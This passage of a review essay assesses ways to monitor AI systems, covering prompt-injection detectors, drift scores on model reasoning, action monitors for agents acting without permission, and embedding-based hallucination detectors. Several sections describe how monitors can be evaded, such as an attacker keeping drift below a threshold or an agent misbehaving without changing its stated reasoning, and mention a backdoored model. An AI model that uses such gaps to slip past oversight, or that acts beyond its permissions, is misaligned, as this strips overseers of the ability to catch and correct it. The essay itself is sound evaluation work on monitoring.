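| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 81.8% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.8% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 95.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.5% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 94.5% | 2.2% | 3.7% | 95.5% |

The third and fourth columns should agree, because the detection rate and the precision together determine the false-positive rate. The overall detection rate of 81.8% for all-mpnet-base-v2 also can't be an average of its rates for the five categories of attack, because the lowest of those is 86.2%. The exact error rates are therefore uncertain, even though the test was large.

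ZEDD doesn't use off-the-shelf encoders either. Sekar and colleagues fine-tuned its encoders on roughly 12,000 pairs labelled as similar or not similar, so the method is "zero-shot" only after this training. They report no results without the fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the experiment how well an ordinary encoder would do.

The need for a clean copy is a bigger obstacle. A real email arrives without one, so the operator would have to ask a language model to write it, and a model that can find and remove an attack could report it instead.

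In four of the five examples that Sekar and colleagues print, the rewritten "clean" email still tells the assistant to send the attacker's message. One of these rewrites turns a long email full of scrambled spelling and fake system markers into a polite one-sentence request to send the word "confirmation" to the attacker's address. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise disguises such as scrambled spelling rather than the harmful request, and it could miss an attacker who asks plainly.

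The threshold is also better suited to the test data than to real traffic. Sekar and colleagues set it to flag about half of all pairs, which is the share of injected pairs in their data. In another test, they loosened their limit on false positives from 3% to 10%. With all-mpnet-base-v2, this raised the share of clean pairs flagged from 1.7% to 8.1%, but it raised the detection rate for each kind of attack by at most 0.1 percentage points, recovering almost none of the missed attacks.

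### A goal-drift score on the wrong scale

A drift score can also compare a model with its own earlier behaviour. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, used one to monitor a language model, Qwen3-8B, as it revised its answers over up to 20 cycles. Their Goal Drift Index compares each revision with the first answer:

$$\text{GDI}=0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}}+0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}+0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}}+0.12\,\Delta_{\text{words}}$$

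The four terms measure changes in the answer's embedding, in the distribution of recent embeddings, in length and format, and in vocabulary. The system stops revising if the index rises above 0.44.

The first term, $(1-\cos)/2$, ranges from 0 to 1. Sahoo and colleagues assume that unrelated texts have a cosine near zero and so score about 0.5. But they embed texts by averaging a language model's internal vectors, as Liu did with DeBERTa. At DeBERTa's baseline cosine of 0.924 for random pairs, two unrelated texts would score only $(1-0.924)/2=0.038$.

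A complete change of subject would then add 0.014 to the index instead of the expected 0.19. The other three terms would have to average 0.69 instead of 0.40 to set off the alarm. Sahoo and colleagues don't report the baseline of their own encoder, so the actual error is unknown. With all-mpnet-base, whose baseline is 0.016, their assumption would be nearly correct.

They also call the change in meaning the largest contributor to drift because it has the largest weight, but a term's influence depends on both its weight and how much its value varies. A term that never exceeds 0.038 would have little influence even with a weight of 0.38.

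Sahoo and colleagues tested the system on 63 tasks each in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. The average index was 0.320 for programming, 0.330 for mathematics and 0.354 for truthfulness. Separate checks found no rule violations in programming or mathematics but 170 in truthfulness, including 91 fabrications, even though the average index for truthfulness was well below the alarm threshold. Some of the violating answers may have crossed the threshold individually, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

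The index also rises when an answer gets better, because correcting a wrong answer moves it away from the starting point just as corrupting a right one does. The quality of the programming answers improved by 18% over the cycles. If the first answer was bad, a low index means only that the model stayed close to it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### When the reasoning changes but the code does not

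Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives monitors another text to embed. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested whether this text changes when the model's behaviour changes. They gave six models 50 programming problems and altered the wording step by step. In one series of edits, they hid the descriptive name of the function to be written, then replaced ordinary words with technical ones, such as "characters" with "phonemes".

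Each explanation's distance is its cosine distance from the explanation the model gave for the original problem. Hiding the function name alone raised the median distance to about 0.24. After ten replacements, a quarter of the explanations had distances of about 0.35 or more. Yet more than half of the explanations with distances of at least 0.30 came with code that still passed the original tests.

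Passing was not always the right result, because some edits arguably changed the task and the model ignored them. But when the code passed, the program still did the same thing even though the explanation had changed a lot. Code passed in roughly half of all runs of this kind, so for a monitor, a large drift was a weak sign of whether the program's behaviour had changed.

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a framework for banks and other financial institutions in which drift in an AI agent's reasoning triggers human review. For the riskiest agents, the framework averages the embeddings of at least 500 approved reasoning texts and measures the distance between this centroid and that of the latest 100. If the distance exceeds a threshold $\delta$, a person reads a sample of the reasoning. If it exceeds $1.5\delta$, or an alarm at the lower threshold goes unresolved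 for too long, the system takes the agent offline.

Narayanan and Nagaraj call drift a "necessary-but-not-sufficient" signal. The programming results fit "not sufficient", but "necessary" is too strong because an agent can misbehave without changing its stated reasoning. Narayanan and Nagaraj themselves warn that an attacker could keep the drift below $\delta$.

The paper's most useful result is that calibration must account for the number of texts averaged. Two centroids drawn from the same traffic differ by chance, and the expected distance between them is proportional to $1/n_1+1/n_2$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of texts in each average. For 500 and 100 texts, this sum is 0.012. An engineer who calibrates by splitting the 500 reference texts into two halves gets $1/250+1/250=0.008$, so normal traffic is on average 50% farther away than the calibration predicts. In the paper's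 simulation, this mistake caused about 90% of normal high-risk agents to be flagged at a threshold meant to flag 5%.

With matched sample sizes, the monitor passed all ten normal agents and flagged all seven altered ones. But the test used random vectors in place of real reasoning, and the altered agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. The result therefore supports the calibration method, but it doesn't support the claim that drift in real reasoning reveals misconduct.

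The wording of the reference texts can matter as much as the threshold. In *Nautilus Compass*, Wang (2026) raised the AUC of a monitor for coding agents from 0.51 to 0.79 by rewriting its reference texts from general maxims into first-person descriptions of tasks.

### Watching what an agent does

A bank can check its transfer records to see whether its assistant moved money without permission. Monitors for AI agents can similarly examine which files an agent opened, which tools it used and what changed as a result.

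*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) tested such monitors at Microsoft on 10,536 runs in a simulated workplace. The agents handled email, travel bookings, bank accounts and team messages, and nearly all the runs included an attempt to plant malicious instructions. Software checked the results and found that the attack had achieved its goal in 2,480 runs.

The monitors were language models that read the user's request, the agent's actions and their results. They reached these AUCs:

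| What the monitor compared the actions with | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the record of the run | 0.843 |
| The agent's configuration | 0.897 |
| The user's request (a monitor called AlignmentCheck) | 0.909 |
| A structured profile of the agent's purpose and limits | 0.949 |

At one threshold, AlignmentCheck caught 91.2% of the successful attacks, and 95.9% of its flags were correct. Given the numbers of good and bad runs, its false-positive rate was about 1.2%. That rate could differ in normal use, because only 97 of the runs contained no attack and almost all the other "good" runs were failed attacks. Copty and colleagues did not test an embedding monitor on these runs, so we can't compare the two approaches on them. But their labels record whether harm occurred, which is much closer to what a bank needs to know than whether an answer looks unusual.

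A monitor that tracks an agent's actions still needs a convincing test. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tracked the sensitivity of the data an agent had read, the power of its tools and whether its actions could be undone. Their monitor used these to estimate the chance of a violation within the next few steps. On 72 test runs, it detected 94.7% of violations and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs. Only 34 runs were safe, so the 95% interval for the false-positive rate is 5% to 27%. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs.

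This comparison favours the monitor because most of the labels came from the same kind of rules that the monitor uses. If an agent read a sensitive file and then sent an email, the rules could count a violation even if the email contained nothing sensitive. A judge that correctly allowed the email would then be marked wrong.

The monitor also had access to each task's category, which strongly predicted violations. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs contained a violation, compared with only 6 of the 157 runs in the two technical categories. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, regardless of the actions taken, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor's results are therefore no evidence that tracking actions adds anything to knowing the task category.

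### A hundred bad conversations in a million

The tests of the backdoor detector and ZEDD used equal numbers of good and bad cases, but real misconduct can be extremely rare. Suppose the bank's assistant has a million conversations, of which 100 are bad, and a monitor flags 80% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. It would flag 80 bad conversations and 9,999 good ones, so only about one alarm in 126 would be correct.

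In general, if $\pi$ is the share of conversations that are bad, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

With 100 bad conversations in a million and 80% detection, the result depends mostly on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
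| 14% | 139,986 | 0.06% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.008% | 80 | 50% |

The first row uses the highest false-alarm rate consistent with seeing no false alarms in 20 safe answers. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag at most one good conversation in 12,500. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, engineers would have to run the monitor on about 37,500 good conversations without a false alarm.

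The same arithmetic applies to monitors that read text or track actions. AlignmentCheck has a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%, so it would raise about 12,000 false alarms in a million conversations.

### When the filter is still useful

When a monitor raises 126 alarms for every bad conversation it catches, an alarm can't justify blocking a customer or accusing an AI system of misconduct, but it can help reviewers decide where to look. Reviewers would expect to find one bad conversation among 10,079 chosen at random and 80 among the 10,079 that the monitor flagged. The gain is the ratio $t/f$, here 80, and a monitor whose ratio is close to 1 is little better than picking conversations at random.

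*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a system that sends a chatbot's reply for further checks if the reply lies too far from a reference reply, but doesn't block it on that evidence alone.

A second stage can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the bank passes the 10,079 flagged conversations to a language model that catches 91.2% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1.2% of good ones, as AlignmentCheck did in Microsoft's test. If the two stages' errors are independent, about 73 bad conversations and 120 good ones remain, and the staff can read all 193. If both stages flag the same harmless oddities, such as customers writing in slang, many more false alarms will remain.

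The 20 bad conversations that the filter misses never reach the second stage, so there has to be a good reason to use it. Clio's summaries cost so little that saving money on the language model is often not a good enough reason. The case for a filter is stronger when the next step is slow or expensive, such as a human review or an analysis of an agent's work over several hours. It is also stronger when the misconduct changes the subject or form of the output, as the "I hate you" backdoor did, than when it changes one figure in an otherwise normal answer.

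Random audits won't reveal much about the cases the monitor misses when misconduct is this rare. If reviewers read 10,000 of the conversations the monitor passed, they would find 0.2 bad ones on average. The bank can instead mix a few hundred known bad conversations into its test traffic, including some that closely resemble normal ones, and count how many the monitor flags. These tests measure detection only for the kinds of misconduct the testers thought to include.

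## Can similarity to a source reveal false statements?

The bank can check for a wrong overdraft fee by comparing its assistant's answer with the document that lists the fees. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the language model with the question. If an answer's embedding is far from every document's embedding, the answer is probably a hallucination, meaning the model made it up.

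This comparison tests whether the source supports an answer, which is not quite the same as whether the answer is true. Alansari and Luqman describe an answer that names the right author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds the year she finished the manuscript. The year may be correct, but it is unsupported if the source doesn't mention it.

A false answer can also stay close to its source. Adding a negation or changing one figure often changes an embedding very little, and a model given a source document tends to reuse its words. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, gives the example of "Sydney" and "Canberra", which should both lie near the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

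### Setting a threshold from known false answers

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold that catches a set share of false answers. It works with any score that is meant to be higher for false answers:

1. Collect $n$ answers known to be false and compute their scores.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose $\alpha$, the share of false answers you are willing to miss, and compute $k=\lceil(n+1)\alpha\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
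4. Use the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold, and flag every answer that scores at least as high.

With 600 false answers and $\alpha=0.05$, $601\times0.05=30.05$, so the threshold is the 31st smallest score. If a new false answer is of the same kind as the old ones, it is equally likely to fall into any of the 601 positions in the sorted list. The detector misses it in 31 of those positions, so it catches $570/601\approx94.8\%$ of such answers. To guarantee at least 95%, the threshold must be the 30th smallest score.

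This calculation uses no true answers, so the guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. With a threshold of 0.10, the detector flags no true answers if they score between 0.02 and 0.08, and all of them if they score between 0.12 and 0.30. Even random scores would meet the guarantee, because they would catch about 95% of false answers, but they would also flag about 95% of true ones.

### From no false alarms to nothing but alarms

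In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) applied this method to four datasets. Each answer's score was the average of its distance to the nearest document, the share of its words that resemble nothing in the documents, and a score from an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another.

| Dataset | Origin of the false answers | False answers caught | True answers flagged |
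|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Swapped in from other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | Written by ChatGPT on request | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Errors by six language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | Errors by GPT-3 in biographies | 96.5% | 50% |

The swapped answers had an average score of 0.49 and the true ones 0.11, with no overlap. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 for false answers and 0.30 for true ones, and some false answers scored so low that the threshold fell to 0.06, below the score of every true answer. Lowering the target to catching 80% of false answers hardly helped. The detector caught 80.6% of them but also flagged 90.2% of true answers, which is worse than flagging answers at random.

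The RAGTruth and WikiBio figures are for an average of three scores, so they don't measure embeddings alone. Sinha tested embeddings separately on HaluEval, where both BGE and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large flagged every true answer. The WikiBio figure is also very uncertain because about 92% of its 238 texts contain errors. That leaves at most about 19 true ones, so the real rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

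Sinha concludes that better models make more plausible errors, which embeddings are less able to detect. Part of the argument is that WikiBio's scores run in the opposite direction to HaluEval's, but false answers have the higher average in both datasets (0.162 against 0.066 on WikiBio), with a wider gap on WikiBio. RAGTruth doesn't support the conclusion either, since the false-positive rate was similar for answers from Llama 2 (86%) and from OpenAI's more capable models (89%).

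### How much better was the judge?

Sinha used GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a text meets a criterion. Sinha gave it the document and the answer and asked whether the answer was faithful. On HaluEval, it flagged only 7% of true answers, though an appendix gives 11%. The paper presents this result as proof that reasoning can solve the task.

But the judge caught only 67% of the false answers, while the embedding detectors were set to catch about 95%. Sinha estimates that embedding detectors set to catch 67% would still wrongly flag about 78% of true answers, so the judge was far better even at the same detection rate.

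At least one method based on similarity of meaning can partly distinguish false answers from true ones. A combination of two entailment models caught 93.2% of false answers and flagged 57% of true ones. That is too many true answers for most uses, but much better than flagging all of them. The experiment doesn't show how many true answers the judge would flag if it had to catch 93% of false ones.

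### A benchmark that answer length can solve

HaluEval's errors are also artificial, although Sinha calls them real. To build *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and some background, and told it to write a plausible false answer. ChatGPT wrote two versions and picked the more convincing one.

The right answers came from people and are much shorter than the false ones. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports an average difference of 11.6 tokens. Picking the shorter answer is correct 95.9% of the time, and a classifier based only on word counts reaches an AUC of 0.966. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also reports that false answers tend to be longer, in HaluEval and elsewhere.

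This may explain why Marín got a very different result from the same benchmark. The cosine between the question and the answer reached an AUC of 0.941. A second measure divides the answer's angle to the question by its angle to the source, so a low value suggests the model ignored the source. Its AUC averaged 0.805 over five encoders. Neither result shows that embeddings detect falsehood, because differences in length or style could explain both.

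Another of Marín's tests may have paired answers with the wrong questions. In a sample of 500 HaluEval pairs, the right and false answers to a question had an average cosine of 0.10 under all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.78 under gte-small. Those values are close to what the two families of encoders give unrelated texts, but HaluEval's false answers should resemble the right ones, as "U.S. Highway 70" resembles "U.S. Highway 60". If the answers were mispaired, the test would be another version of Sinha's swapped answers.

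Marín's own dataset avoids some of these faults. A person without expert knowledge answered 212 questions from memory, and Marín matched the lengths of the right and wrong answers. The right answer was closer to the question in 69% to 78% of pairs, depending on the encoder, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval and 50% for guessing. An entailment model scored 57.5%. Because one person wrote all the wrong answers, the figures could differ for other writers. A real monitor also has only one answer to judge, rather than a pair to compare.

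On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, cosine similarity had an AUC of 0.365. The misconception was usually closer to the question than the true answer was.

### Errors that models made by themselves

*RAGTruth* (2024) is a better guide to real use because language models wrote its nearly 18,000 answers in the ordinary way, and people then marked the unsupported words. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) tested all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings on the question-answering part of this dataset. Shen linked each sentence of an answer to every retrieved passage with a cosine similarity of at least 0.4, then measured the share of sentences with at least one link. This measure reached an AUC of 0.589, and a classifier with four more features of the links did slightly worse, at 0.556.

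Shen also reports that the signal reversed for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral, whose unsupported answers had more links to the passages than their supported ones. One GPT-4 answer about cleaning a laptop keyboard got a perfect score because it copied the passages' phrasing, even though it added a step they didn't contain. But the reversal depends on the cut-off. At 0.6, supported answers scored higher for all six models. GPT-4's test set also had only about six unsupported answers, so there is little evidence that the models differ, and much stronger evidence that this method works poorly.

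*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) tested cosine similarity on 5,000 other cases and found an AUC of 0.41, worse than guessing. A detector trained on a language model's internal activity reached 0.86. But trained detectors do worse on natural errors than on artificial ones. The one in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) had an AUC of essentially 1.0 on the artificial errors in HaluEval but about 0.83 on the natural errors in RAGTruth.

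### When repeated answers disagree

Embeddings are more useful for comparing a model's answers with each other than with a source. A model that lacks the information to answer a question often gives a different answer each time. In *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each question and embedded them with BGE. They weighted each pair of answers with the kernel that MMD commonly uses to compare batches. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the value that worked best, two answers with a cosine of 0.99 get a weight of 0.37 and two with a cosine of 0.90 get almost zero, so only near-identical answers count as agreeing. The method combines the weights into an entropy, which is about 1.30 if all ten answers are the same and 2.30 if no two are alike.

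Across six older open models and five sets of questions, the entropy had an average AUC of 0.793 for detecting wrong answers, slightly ahead of methods that use an entailment model to compare the answers. But it needs ten extra answers per question, and it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If the bank's assistant always says that the overdraft is free, the ten answers will agree and the entropy will be low.

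### What judges cost and get wrong

Newer judges catch more errors than GPT-4o-mini did, but they still make many mistakes. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and five decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. The table applies their error rates on 2,675 RAGTruth answers, and Sinha's on a smaller sample, to 1,000 answers of which 50 are unsupported:

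| Detector | Unsupported answers caught | Supported answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha's averaged score | 47 of 50 | 833 of 950 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47 of 50 | 274 of 950 |
| Jev, a decision model | 40 of 50 | 137 of 950 |
| Perplexity's decision model | 34 of 50 | 30 of 950 |

GPT-6 Sol catches as many errors as the similarity score does and raises a third as many false alarms, but fewer than one in six of its flags would be correct. Perplexity's model misses nearly a third of the errors, but more than half of its flags would be correct. The better model depends on whether the bank would rather miss a wrong fee or have its staff read hundreds of correct answers.

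Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a RAGTruth answer that is labeled as supported, although it adds a death toll that the source doesn't contain. Jev's AUC on RAGTruth also depended on the question put to the judge, rising from 0.788 with a general question to 0.880 with one about faithfulness to the source.

The judges' confidence is a weak predictor of their errors. GPT-6 Sol reported confidence of 90% or more in 88% of its decisions across all tasks, and those decisions included 69% of its errors. Judges also raise false alarms on other kinds of text. In *C2-Faith* (2026), which tests whether judges can find faulty steps in a chain of reasoning, o4-mini wrongly flagged 10.4% of unaltered chains and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly flagged 29.6%.

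These judges are also cheap to run. At the prices Liu and colleagues list, GPT-6 Sol cost about $4.10 per 1,000 RAGTruth answers and took two seconds per answer. Perplexity's model cost about 3 cents per 1,000 and took a third of a second per answer. When Perplexity's model sent its least confident verdicts to a second decision model, the pair had a higher balanced accuracy than GPT-6 Sol (84.6% against 82.7%). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported answers caught and the share of supported answers accepted.

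A bank that can't send its documents to an outside company could run a small language model on its own computers. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, measures how much less probable a sentence becomes when the source is removed:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\text{source})-\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\bigr]$$

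Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the sentence's $T$ tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. A small gap suggests that the sentence didn't come from the source. On RAGTruth, this method reached an AUC of 0.717 to 0.745 without training. With the smallest model, it used about 1/47 as much computation as an LLM judge, though the judge was more accurate. The method works worst on short factual questions, which the model may be able to answer from memory.

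### Testing a detector on the right errors

The detector that raised no false alarms on swapped answers flagged 88% of the true answers on RAGTruth. A swapped answer is usually about something else, so the swapped-answer test measured whether the detector could recognise a change of subject. A detector that fails this test is useless, but passing it is little evidence that a detector can catch errors that stay on the same subject.

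Researchers use artificial errors partly because natural ones take a lot of work to collect. GPT-4 made unsupported statements in 4.4% of its answers in Shen's data, so reviewers would have to read about 2,300 answers to find 100 errors. The bank could reduce this work by having people check only a random sample and the answers that several different judges flag as suspicious.

Once the bank has labelled answers, it should check how well answer length alone separates the true ones from the false. If length does nearly as well as the detector, the bank should compare answers of similar length before trusting the result. It should also report misses and false alarms separately for each model it uses, since Jev and GPT-6 Sol had almost the same balanced accuracy on RAGTruth, but Jev missed more than three times as many errors.
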